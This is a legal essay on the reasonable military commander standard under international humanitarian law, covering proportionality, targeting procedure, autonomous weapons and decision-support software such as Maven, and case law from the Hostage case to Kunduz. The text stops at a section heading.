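# The reasonable military commander standard and the point at which the law of war requires a human assessment

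## The rules on attack and the steps that lead to one

The reasonable military commander standard is a test in the law of war that compares an attacker's decision with what a reasonable commander could have decided in the same circumstances, with the information available at the time. Lawyers use it where the treaty rules on attack require judgement, especially when weighing expected harm to civilians against expected military gain. The phrase does not appear in the rules themselves.

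The comparison is simplest when one officer picks the target and orders the attack. Machines now do parts of that work. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that targeting software called Maven was central to the US strikes on Iran in 2026, which settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Some weapons, once a person has switched them on, find and strike targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a dedicated treaty. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that they gave themselves two more years at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. In the meantime, existing law governs these weapons like any others.

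### The rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. Its main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds most states but not the United States, Israel or Turkey. States outside the treaty are bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states generally do and accept as law. The treaty and customary law overlap considerably. For example, the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists customary rules 15 to 21 beside the treaty's article on precautions.

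Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Soldiers who return fire from a trench are therefore attacking, and the same rules bind them. (Lawyers dispute when an attack begins, and whether each strike, meaning each single application of force to a person or object, is an attack of its own.)

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines an object as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge can therefore stop being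 a military objective within days. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The ban also covers shelling a town as though several separate military objectives in it were a single target.

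When in doubt, an attacker bound by the Protocol must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Customary law may differ from the treaty on this point. In a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the alliance's manual on choosing and engaging targets, the United States denied that customary law contains any such presumption.

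An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal. The proportionality rule, set out in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits launching an attack if the expected incidental civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 sets out the precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and they must refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. An attack must be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military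 or that the harm would be excessive. The treaty does not specify who must cancel or suspend it, and lawyers disagree about whom Article 57 as a whole addresses.

Applying these rules depends partly on facts, partly on forecasts and partly on judgment. Suppose a unit finds what appears to be a rocket launcher parked beside a block of flats. Whether it is a launcher or a crane, exactly where it stands and how many people are at home are questions of fact, even if the answers are hard to get. The attacker must also forecast the harm and the advantage, because the rules apply to what the attacker foresees and not to what later happens. But no sensor reading settles whether the expected deaths would be excessive. Someone, or something, has to compare them with the value of putting the launcher out of action, and the treaty supplies no common unit for doing so. Whether the advantage is "definite"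 depends on the plan behind the attack. What is "feasible" depends on what else the force needs its weapons and time for; the ICRC casebook mentions the need to keep certain weapons for later and more important targets. Distinction is mostly a matter of recognition when the target is a tank in open desert, but often not when the targets are people, because NATO members interpret direct participation in hostilities differently.

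In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) call such findings value judgements that the law requires. They leave open how far armed forces may delegate these judgements to machines.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces apply these rules throughout a long staff process. NATO divides it into six phases, and a student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff lists the same six under nearly the same names. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, examined an earlier version of NATO's doctrine phase by phase and found legal checks throughout, starting well before anyone fires.

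The targeting cycle starts with the commander's objectives. NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or military supply, and the commander of the joint force sets the operation's goals and limits. People make these decisions, but software such as Maven can show them the situation. An analyst quoted by Newsmax describes Maven as an overlay that combines sensor data, satellite imagery and information about troops.

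The next step is target development. Analysts break the adversary's forces down into systems and single elements, and collect enough information on each candidate target to identify and locate it. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, then validates targets, which includes checking them against the law. Protected sites go on a no-strike list. Maven software already picks out enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stores from satellite, drone and radar data, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report that draws on Reuters. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven uses more than 179 data feeds. She says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

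In the third phase, capabilities analysis, staff match weapons to targets. Certified analysts estimate the collateral damage based on the target's surroundings, the type of weapon, and the method and time of attack. The duty to choose less harmful means has much of its effect in this phase, because staff can still switch to another weapon. Computer models help with the estimate, and Maven can assess the available assets and present options to a commander.

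The commander then decides, and the approved list of priority targets is a formal order to engage them. Under NATO doctrine, the commander must decide for each target whether the collateral damage would be excessive, even when the estimated damage is within a level that higher authorities have approved. The estimate is there to aid that judgement and "not replace" it. According to tportal, Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, similarly maintains that its software makes no decisions on lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

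During mission planning and execution, the unit that received the task examines much of this again in more detail, including the direction of attack, the daily movements of civilians and the way a munition fragments. Those who carry out the attack must positively identify the target and break off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. A superior's approval does not relieve them of their own legal duties. At this stage, software tracks targets and steers munitions, and in some weapons it also recognises the target and triggers the use of force.

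Assessment is the last step of the cycle. Staff work out what the strike damaged, track civilian casualties and advise the commander whether to attack again, which requires them to consider collateral damage again. The kind of image analysis used to find targets can also compare a site before and after the strike.

### Planned and time-critical targeting

Completing all six phases takes time, and some targets move. In what NATO calls deliberate targeting, staff validate the target in advance, and forces attack it at a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or that staff finish developing, too late for deliberate targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. The unit then follows a shorter sequence, which NATO labels find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The "target" step includes the checks on collateral damage and the rules of engagement, as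 well as the final approval. When contact with the enemy leaves no time even for this sequence, troops fight under their standing rules of engagement and the law.

For the most urgent targets, which NATO calls time-sensitive targets, the commander uses a matrix to set out beforehand which kinds of target qualify, who may approve an engagement and how much collateral damage that person may accept. The commander may accept more risk in order to strike at once, but only within the limits of IHL. So in an ordinary operation without autonomous weapons, some of the thinking about a strike can happen before the target is found.

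Roorda observes that at any moment a force knows some targets individually, such as a certain vehicle at a certain place, and has approved others only as a class, such as all enemy vehicles of one type. In dynamic targeting, staff still gather data on the particular vehicle before anyone engages it. With an autonomous weapon, software can instead make this last step from the class to the individual target.

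### Where a human assessment could fall

A human assessment is a person's own judgment of whether an attack meets the legal rules. It could take place at three points in the life of a weapon and an operation.

System design comes before any operation. Engineers and military authorities build target profiles, limits and thresholds into a weapon and test it. A target profile is a general description of what will trigger the weapon, such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. The people at this stage can know the weapon very well, but they do not know the place, time or military plan of a particular attack.

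Target selection is the choice of the particular person or object to strike: this launcher, beside these flats.

Engagement approval is the decision to let force be applied. It may cover one target, as when a sniper pulls the trigger, or a whole mission, as in Roorda's example of a platform programmed to find and engage enemy tanks in a certain area. That platform releases its munition only after recognising a tank, but people lose their influence over the result earlier, when they launch the platform. If operators can reprogram a cruise missile in flight, they keep their influence until reprogramming is no longer possible. For an autonomous weapon, the decisive act is activation, after which it needs no further human action to select and strike targets.

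Who selects the target is also what separates three kinds of system that public debate often runs together.

| System | Who selects the target | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guided weapon | A person | Force against that target |
| Decision-support system | A person, from what the software proposes | Force against each target accepted |
| Autonomous weapon system | The weapon, by matching sensor data to a target profile | Activation, often for a whole mission |

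A guided missile may contain a great deal of software and still only fly to the target that someone chose for it. A remotely operated drone can belong in the same category because, as Anews notes, the operator may make every decision on targeting and force. The Pentagon and Palantir describe Maven as a decision-support system. Boulanin and colleagues point out that those who configure and use an autonomous weapon will not necessarily know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the resulting force.

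The boundaries are less clear in a network. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN expert group in which states discuss these weapons, agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with lethal result and without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), objects that this wording defines a system by what the combination can do. A sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it and a distant launcher may fire, and the parts may change from one engagement to the next. Read literally, the description could cover a component that now supports human decisions and later feeds an autonomous weapon.

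In all of these arrangements, people set the aims, choose the weapon and decide where and when to use it. *Targeting Law* (2020), a book chapter that applies a six-step targeting process to autonomous weapons, rejects the idea that such operations could have no human involvement, and Roorda argues much the same. The disagreement is over which human decisions, if any, must include a legal assessment of the attack. For example, the assessment might be required when an engineer sets the threshold at which a shape counts as a launcher, when an analyst accepts one launcher from a list on a screen, or when an officer activates a weapon over a stretch of road for six hours.

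## What the reasonable military commander standard asks

The proportionality rule includes no test for whether an attacker applied it properly. Courts, governments and a committee of lawyers developed one over about half a century. Their formulas overlap but differ slightly in what they require.

### Where the wording comes from

Discussions of the standard usually start with the German devastation of Finnmark, the northernmost province of Norway. In September 1944 Finland made a separate peace with the Soviet Union and told German troops to leave within fourteen days. General Lothar Rendulic, who commanded the German 20th Mountain Army, withdrew into Norway under Soviet attack. In mid-October Berlin recalled his four best divisions, about half his strength. He ordered the devastation on 29 October. His troops destroyed villages, isolated houses, bridges, roads and ports to hinder a Soviet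 pursuit that never came on the scale he expected. *Occupied Norway 1940–1945*, a chapter in *Honest Errors?*, dates the devastation and the forced evacuation of civilians from October 1944 to February 1945.

A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in what became known as the Hostage case, because most of it concerned the killing of hostages and reprisal prisoners in the Balkans. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibited the destruction of enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently required it. In its judgment of February 1948 the tribunal accepted that, in retrospect, the facts could well support a finding that no such necessity had existed. It acquitted Rendulic of this charge anyway, since it felt "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". The Soviet army had several land routes and enough ships to land behind his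 lines, and cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. On those conditions, the tribunal held, he could "honestly conclude" that the destruction was urgently necessary. (It convicted him on other charges and sentenced him to twenty years.)

Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. Its key word is "honest", and the tribunal did not mention a reasonable commander in that passage. But honesty alone was not enough. The tribunal also asked whether the facts Rendulic had were sufficient for his conclusion. In the general part of the judgment (reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7*, 1948), the tribunal rejected the defendants' view that military necessity was "a matter to be determined by them". It also held that an army commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports sent to his own headquarters.

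The case is a limited precedent for proportionality because it concerned property destroyed in a retreat, and nobody had to weigh expected civilian deaths against the value of a target. Its outcome is also contested. *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, another chapter in the same collection, argues that the tribunal did not consider all the available information. The International Military Tribunal had found Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, guilty on the same facts 500 days earlier.

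At least twelve states, among them Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared on ratifying Additional Protocol I that commanders must be judged by the information they had at the time. The Australian declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, refers to information from all sources that is "available to them at the relevant time". The British statement, in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, uses the phrase "reasonably available". In July 2011 the UK Government amended its military manual to add the word "reasonably" there too.

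The extra word "reasonably" can matter. A report in an alliance's files is literally available, but it may not be reasonably available to a battery commander who has twenty minutes. The word can also count against a commander, because information that was easy to get was reasonably available even if nobody fetched it. Both declarations cover information and timing, but not whose sense of value decides when harm is excessive.

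A committee of lawyers took up that question in 2000. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a UN court, had asked it to review NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, in which about 500 civilians died over 10,484 strike sorties. In its published report, the committee advised against opening an investigation. It found the proportionality rule easy to state but hard to apply, except in clear cases. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there knit socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In less clear cases, the committee thought, a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably assign different values to military advantage and civilian injury. Commanders with different doctrine, experience and national histories would not always agree either. The committee therefore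 suggested that the relative values "must be that of the 'reasonable military commander'". It accepted that there would be room for argument in close cases, but thought that in many others reasonable commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

This is the best-known statement of the standard, but its legal authority is modest. The committee was advising a prosecutor on whether to investigate crimes, and it offered the formula as a suggestion without citing any support. The committee did not coin the phrase. *Empathy at War*, another chapter in *Honest Errors?*, traces it back to at least the 1970s. The chapter also found a "reasonable colonel" in the writings of the American scholar William O'Brien, who credited the expression to the jurist Ernst Feilchenfeld. It reports a failed attempt to verify that attribution.

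Three years later, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) worded the test differently in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Galić had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, and the prosecution accused him of a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. The chamber asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made "reasonable use" of the information at hand, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties. It added that the basic obligation to spare civilians as much as possible must guide the attacker. The chamber considered the shelling of a crowd of 200 civilians and a significant but unknown number of unarmed, off-duty soldiers, and found that an attacker would have expected clearly excessive harm.

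| Source | Whose standpoint | Which information | What the source asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage judgment, 1948 | The accused general | Conditions as they appeared to him | Could he honestly conclude that necessity required the destruction? |
| State declarations | Those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks | What is available, or reasonably available, at the time | No question of their own; they govern how to read the treaty's rules |
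| NATO bombing report, 2000 | A reasonable military commander | What an effective intelligence system would collect | How much is the advantage worth compared with the civilian harm? |
| Galić judgment, 2003 | A reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances | What was available, put to reasonable use | Could that person have expected excessive casualties? |

The Galić formula does not mention a military commander, but it is more explicit than the NATO report about what the imagined person must do with information. Later writers often merge the two, and most people now mean the merged version when they refer to the standard.

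### The parts of the test

A reviewer applying the merged test must decide whose perspective to take, what information that person could have had, which moment to judge from, and what question to ask.

The imagined commander has military knowledge, such as how valuable a crossroads is to a retreating brigade or how far fragments from a given shell will fly. In June 2016, the ICRC and Université Laval brought about twenty experts from sixteen countries to Quebec, where they debated, among other subjects, how much else this commander shares with the real attacker. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports their debate without naming the speakers or committing the ICRC to any position. The experts accepted that rank and role can affect what is reasonable. A general with a large staff has more information than a platoon leader and so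 must meet a stricter test. But if an army gives an untrained officer a decision beyond that officer's ability, the party to the conflict remains responsible for the resulting violation, however a criminal court might later judge the officer.

The rule binds every soldier, since every soldier acts for a party to the conflict, but the experts expected most of the weighing to happen during planning. An infantryman who finds unexpected civilians at the objective is more likely to stop and report than to weigh their lives against the value of the operation. Some pilots never see the target, because their bombs fly to preprogrammed coordinates.

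The test covers what the attacker knew and what the attacker should have tried to find out. The NATO bombing committee considered that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets. It left commanders and aircrew some discretion over which resources to use. For part of the campaign, NATO's aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet, too high for a pilot to verify some targets by eye. The committee accepted this because, in its view, modern sensors had made up for the distance in the vast majority of cases. A few failures in a system that usually works would not prove the system inadequate.

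Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, similarly concludes that rockets that destroy civilian housing do not always amount to an indiscriminate attack, because the attacker's obligations depend on the military objectives, the information and resources available, and conditions across the battlefield. A photograph of the ruins does not show these. This does not excuse ignorance that the attacker could easily have corrected. In the Hostage case, the tribunal expected a general who received inadequate reports to demand better ones, and the Galić formula requires "reasonable use" of the available information. A modern commander may also have to make reasonable use of software estimates.

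The rule concerns forecasts, so the judgment is made before the attack. An attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, which the committee reviewed, shows how much this timing can matter. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at the bridge. The person controlling the bomb saw movement too late to divert it, and the bomb hit a passenger train. The bridge was still standing, so the controller chose an aim point at the far end and launched a second bomb. By then the train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit it as well. At least ten people died.

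For the first bomb, a reviewer has to ask what the crew could have expected before launch, including whether they should have known about the trains. The second launch was a new decision by someone who knew a train was on the bridge, so the expected harm has to include harm to the passengers. The committee recommended no investigation of this incident or any other.

Hindsight is hard to avoid in practice because the deaths are visible, while the intelligence behind the attack and the advantage it was meant to bring may stay classified. Gisel reports a suggestion that parties keep records of their decisions and release them after some years, so that outsiders could judge the decisions on the information available at the time. An attacker also has to consider probabilities, since a small advantage may be almost certain while a much larger harm is unlikely. One proposal is to take the likelihood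 of each into account when weighing them. The treaty neither requires nor excludes this method.

The remaining question is whether the expected harm was excessive in relation to the expected advantage. Because the test is relative, even small harm can be excessive. One expert in Quebec recalled that the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven proposed the word "excessive" at the treaty's diplomatic conference when states wanted an alternative to "proportionate", and that they kept it without much discussion. On its face the word may favour the attacker, since large harm is not necessarily excessive. Some of the experts read it more protectively, because the chapters of the treaty in which it appears exist to protect civilians.

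The choice of which harms to count can decide whether an attack is proportionate before any weighing starts. In 1993 Bosnian Croat forces destroyed the Old Bridge of Mostar, which their opponents used to supply the front line. A trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal found the harm to the town's Muslim population disproportionate, citing lost supply routes and "a very significant psychological impact". Ian Henderson and Kate Reece (2018), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, think the chamber got this wrong. The treaty lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, so in their view fear, stress and the inconvenience of a longer route do not count. A shortage of food or medicine could well kill people, but the chamber identified no such deaths. They also argue that the chamber did not really compare the harm with the considerable military value it had found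 in the bridge. The appeals chamber reversed the finding of wanton destruction because the bridge was a military target, and did not rule on proportionality.

Henderson and Reece would count indirect effects as well as harm from the blast itself, with no fixed limit of time or distance, provided the harm is an expected consequence of the attack and more than a mere possibility. Their objection to counting fear is less secure than their complaint about the missing comparison, because Gisel lists mental harm among the subjects on which lawyers still disagree.

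### How an honest commander can fail

Lawyers have long argued over whether the test is subjective or objective. A purely subjective test would depend only on what the attacker sincerely believed, and a purely objective one on the actual facts or on whether the harm exceeded a limit that is the same for everybody. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty allowed for "a fairly broad margin of judgement" and appealed to common sense and good faith. At the Quebec meeting, one expert said the standard remains inherently subjective even though commanders must be rational and honest. Another replied that the law cannot prescribe a subjective evaluation and that nobody trains commanders to make one.

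Gisel cites Wright (2012), *'Excessive' ambiguity*, among others, for a mixed position. On this view, the attacker's estimates of harm and advantage are subjective, but the finding that the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage is objective, because it depends on what a reasonable person or commander would conclude. Several military manuals also combine subjective and objective elements. The US naval handbook and the Canadian manual, for instance, call for an "honest and reasonable" estimate.

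The example of the rocket launcher parked beside a block of flats shows why honesty is not enough. A neighbouring unit tells a battery captain that the residents left last week. She believes it and orders her battery to fire, and thirty people die. A drone report from that morning had been in her unit's system for three hours, but she never opened it. It showed people carrying water into the building. It also showed that the launcher was out of rockets and had lost a wheel, so there was no hurry. She would not have fired if she had known about the residents.

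The captain was sincere, so she would pass a purely subjective test. She fails under the Galić formula because a reasonably well-informed person in her position would have read the report and expected the thirty deaths, which are clearly excessive for a launcher that could neither fire nor move. She would also fail if she had read the report and honestly thought the launcher worth thirty lives, because no reasonable commander would share that valuation even with the same facts.

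It would also be a mistake to judge the captain only by the result. If the families had returned overnight through a cellar, unseen by any patrol or drone, and she had checked everything she could, the same thirty deaths would not put her in breach. The test relies on the facts available to her at the time, but applies an objective standard to how she used them and the value she gave them. This reading fits the sources better than a test based only on the commander's honest belief or only on the result. Even the tribunal that acquitted Rendulic on his honest judgment first asked whether the conditions he faced could support it.

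The standard becomes somewhat more objective as armies build procedures around it. Gisel's experts mentioned legal education, exercises, fixed targeting processes, access to military lawyers, technical help with estimating harm, and referring difficult decisions up the chain of command. A commander who skips an established check will find it harder to call the result reasonable. But none of the experts thought that following a procedure settles the final value judgement, and some warned that reasonableness could not be the sole criterion. Commanders also need a substantive rule to apply. Some of the experts regretted that states had published so little on what "excessive" means, especially because people with military expertise can react very differently to the same scenario.

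### Who the commander is

Henderson and Reece note that the treaty places the duty to respect proportionality on those who plan or decide upon an attack and on those who carry it out. They read "reasonable military commander" as the standard for making or judging a decision, not as a description of who owes the duty. A sergeant who decides on an attack owes it even though he or she is not a senior commander.

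On Henderson and Reece's reading, the phrase "reasonable military commander" does not by itself require a human commander to make each decision when autonomous weapons are used, just as the "reasonable person" of negligence law does not require a particular person to be present at every accident. An argument that the law requires a human assessment needs another basis, such as the words "those who plan or decide upon". The commander standard does not support the opposite view either, because it is a test for decisions and leaves open whether anything short of human judgment can count as one.

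One of the Quebec experts would have dropped the reference to a commander. This expert considered the phrase an import from criminal law and thought reasonableness or proportionality was a sufficient standard for IHL. Several others objected that a reviewer has to assess reasonableness from the position of someone with military training. They also pointed to Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, which make commanders answerable for their subordinates' respect for the law. The phrase does have a criminal-law origin, since the 2000 committee was considering prosecutions and the Hostage case was one. This is less true of the test as a whole, because the states that linked commanders' decisions to the information available at the time were interpreting the treaty's rules on attack and did not refer to any crime.

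The German lawyer Michael Bothe raised a different objection soon after the committee reported. He found the standard unsatisfactory unless one defines the commander "in more civilian terms". An officer's training is a reason to give weight to their forecast of blast damage, but it is much less clear why it should give their view of the worth of a stranger's life more weight than anyone else's. The committee nonetheless applied its standard to the comparison of military advantage with civilian harm. Its best answer is probably that military advantage is half of that comparison, and that people without military experience misjudge it badly. Rendulic made a cruder version of this point in his memoirs, complaining that he had to justify himself to people who admitted they had not "the slightest idea of war". The Galić formula partly avoids this dispute, because its well-informed person needs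 military knowledge but not necessarily an officer's values.

*Empathy at War* argues that the choice of question matters as well as the choice of person. Judges can decide whether an act was reasonable from their own position, using their own sense of what mattered. The chapter maintains that they are compelled to imagine themselves in the commander's position only when asked whether a reasonable commander would have acted that way. In the Grdelica case, for example, a judge who asks only whether launching the second bomb was reasonable may start with the train, while a judge who asks what a reasonable person at the controls would have done has to start with what that person had, which was a screen, a bridge still standing and very little time.

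The two questions will often get the same answer. Where they differ, the second is fairer to the commander and makes it harder to judge with hindsight. But it also determines whose perspective the judge takes, which *Empathy at War* treats as the crucial issue. A judge who takes the commander's perspective does not automatically take that of the people in the train. The chapter also considers how far commanders themselves take other people's perspectives, and cites psychologists who found that power makes people less likely to do so. If that holds for officers, a reasonable commander may have to pay more attention to the people under the bombs than the average commander does.

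### The rule and the war crime

An attack can break the proportionality rule without being a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers disproportionate attacks in international armed conflicts, but its definition is considerably narrower than the rule. The attacker must launch the attack intentionally and "in the knowledge" that it will cause the harm, and the harm must be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The rule in Additional Protocol I does not include "clearly" or "overall", and it refers to harm that an attack may be expected to cause, which does not depend on what the attacker actually knew.

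The NATO bombing committee explained that "clearly" restricts criminal responsibility to cases in which the excess was obvious. The committee's own court, the ICTY, used a different mental threshold, and for unlawful attacks the committee required intention or recklessness, not simple negligence. The ICTY judges in Galić applied the same test to attacks against civilians. They described a reckless attacker as one who accepts the possibility of a result without being certain of it, and a negligent attacker as one who acts without thinking about the consequences at all.

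The experts in Quebec agreed that the IHL standard is "excessive", not "clearly excessive". They also warned against importing the criminal definition into the IHL rule. A court that acquits because the harm was not clearly excessive has not found the attack lawful, and its narrow reading of the crime should not be used to interpret IHL. This is a practical risk because much of the case law on excessive harm comes from criminal trials, and the standard's best-known formula comes from a prosecutor's file.

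In 2015 the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court considered the Israeli boarding of a vessel bound for Gaza, in which ten civilians died. Its reasoning shows how far the criminal inquiry can depend on the attacker's own view. According to Gisel's summary, the office reasoned that the Israeli forces probably regarded the seizure as essential to their blockade, and that they expected low-level violence and some civilian casualties, but not ten deaths. It therefore did not consider the boarding disproportionate.

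The captain who never opened the drone report would probably escape conviction under the Rome Statute, because she did not know that the building was full. Her state would still have violated the proportionality rule. States must suppress all violations of IHL, not only the gravest, and one expert mentioned administrative investigations and recommendations as ways to do this. In her case, investigators would have to find out why a report that had been in the system for three hours never reached the person giving the order to fire.

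## How much discretion the standard leaves

The captain's case was easy because destroying a launcher that can neither fire nor move brings almost no military advantage. Suppose instead that the launcher had been loaded and about to fire on a supply column, and that she had expected an attack on it to kill five people in the flats. Some competent officers would attack, and others would wait for the launcher to drive off. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, observe that reasonable commanders often weigh the same considerations differently, even when the facts are fairly clear. In their view, the law is deliberately a flexible standard rather than a bright-line rule.

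Let *h* be the civilian deaths an attacker expects and *a* the military advantage. The harm is excessive when *h* is greater than *k* × *a*, where *k* is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. The treaty leaves flexibility because it gives no value for *k* and no unit for *a*. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist who has tried to measure what experts think, makes a similar point in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*: "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

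If reasonable commanders hold different values of *k*, the outcome of a review depends heavily on how the reviewer phrases the question. A reviewer who asks what a typical commander *would* have done looks for the middle of the range. A reviewer who asks whether a reasonable commander *could* have ordered the attack must uphold the decision unless the expected harm is too great even at the highest reasonable value of *k*. Reviewers usually ask the second question, so the legal limit falls at the permissive end of professional opinion.

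### Three cases in court

In *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel* (2006), known as the Targeted Killings case, the Supreme Court of Israel reviewed the government's policy of killing people who planned or carried out attacks on Israelis. The strikes sometimes killed bystanders. The petitioners counted nearly 300 members of armed groups and about 150 nearby civilians killed by the end of 2005. Aharon Barak, the court's retired president, wrote the judgment, and two colleagues concurred. He held that the legality of each strike depends on its own facts, and he neither banned the policy nor approved it in general.

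In Barak's two clear examples, soldiers may shoot at a sniper firing from his porch even if they also hit a neighbour or a passer-by, but they may not bomb the building from the air and kill scores of residents. For strikes between these extremes, he divided the questions between judges and officers. Judges decide what the law means, including who counts as a civilian. The decision to carry out a strike rests on military expertise, so judges do not substitute their own view if a reasonable commander could have made that decision. Some questions are both legal and military, and the court reviews these more closely the more legal they are. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is one of these mixed questions, so there is some doubt about how far Israeli judges would defer on it.

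The court was reviewing a policy, so it had no single commander's information to assess and set conditions instead. The army must have well-founded information about the target's identity and activities, must arrest the person if feasible, and must investigate afterwards. The killing of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing, shows why the quality of information matters. In July 2002 Israeli aircraft bombed a house in Gaza City with a one-tonne bomb to kill him, and thirteen civilians also died. An Israeli commission of inquiry concluded in 2011 that the harm was disproportionate in hindsight, but that those who approved the strike had not expected it because of an intelligence failure. The commission found no grounds for criminal charges.

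*Prosecutor v. Gotovina* was mostly about where shells landed. In August 1995 Croatian forces retook the Krajina, a region Serb forces had held for about four years. General Ante Gotovina ordered his artillery to shell Knin and several other towns, for which his gunners had lists of military targets. A trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at those targets or at the towns themselves. It allowed a margin of error of 200 metres and treated shells that fell farther than this from any identified target as evidence of an unlawful attack on civilians. In April 2011 it convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years.

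The appeals chamber unanimously rejected the margin in November 2012. An expert witness had explained that wind, air temperature and muzzle velocity affect where a shell lands, but the trial judges had not shown how they derived 200 metres from such evidence. They had also applied the same figure to towns at different distances from the guns. By three votes to two, the appeals judges then acquitted Gotovina. The majority thought that, without the margin, the shells that landed outside it might have been aimed at moving military targets. The trial chamber had also concluded that firing twelve shells at the apartment of the Krajina Serb leader Milan Martić was disproportionate. The majority objected that the trial judges had not concretely compared the harm with the military advantage or made any findings about casualties or damage.

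In *Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities*, Corn praises the appeals chamber for recognising that attack decisions involve too many variables for a fixed test. Corn, a retired US Army lawyer, had testified as an expert for Gotovina's defence. The appeals judges' reasoning was narrower. They objected to a margin with no evidence behind it, and a future court could still accept one worked out for a particular gun, range and wind. The margin was also a test of aim, so it concerned distinction rather than how many deaths are too many.

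The Kunduz case concerned what a commander knew about a crowd when he ordered an airstrike on it. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river, about seven kilometres from a German base. Colonel Georg Klein, the base's commander, feared that the fighters would use the tankers as bombs. He had infrared video from aircraft, which showed people only as dots, and an informant on the telephone who reported that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. Klein's staff checked this with the informant at least seven times. The crews of two American F-15s offered to fly low over the sandbank first as a warning. Klein declined, and shortly before two the next morning the F-15s dropped two bombs on his order. Many of the people at the tankers were villagers who had come for fuel. Germany later made payments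 for 91 dead and 11 injured.

Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in April 2010. Klein had believed that only insurgents were there, and the German crime of disproportionate attack requires the attacker to be certain that the attack will cause excessive harm. In October 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim for damages by relatives of the dead. It held that German state-liability law does not cover combat abroad, and that Klein had in any case breached no duty, because he had used the sources available to him and could not have recognised that civilians were present. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), brought by a father who had lost two sons, the European Court of Human Rights considered only the quality of Germany's investigation and found it adequate.

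The Federal Court of Justice therefore gave Klein considerable latitude over evidence. He could rely on an informant he could not see to identify a crowd that he could not identify from the video. This is open to criticism, because a low pass would have been an easy precaution and might have scattered the villagers before the bombs fell. But the rulings offer little guidance on proportionality, because if Klein reasonably expected no civilian deaths, nobody had to decide how many would have been acceptable to destroy two tankers.

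### Asking experts for a number

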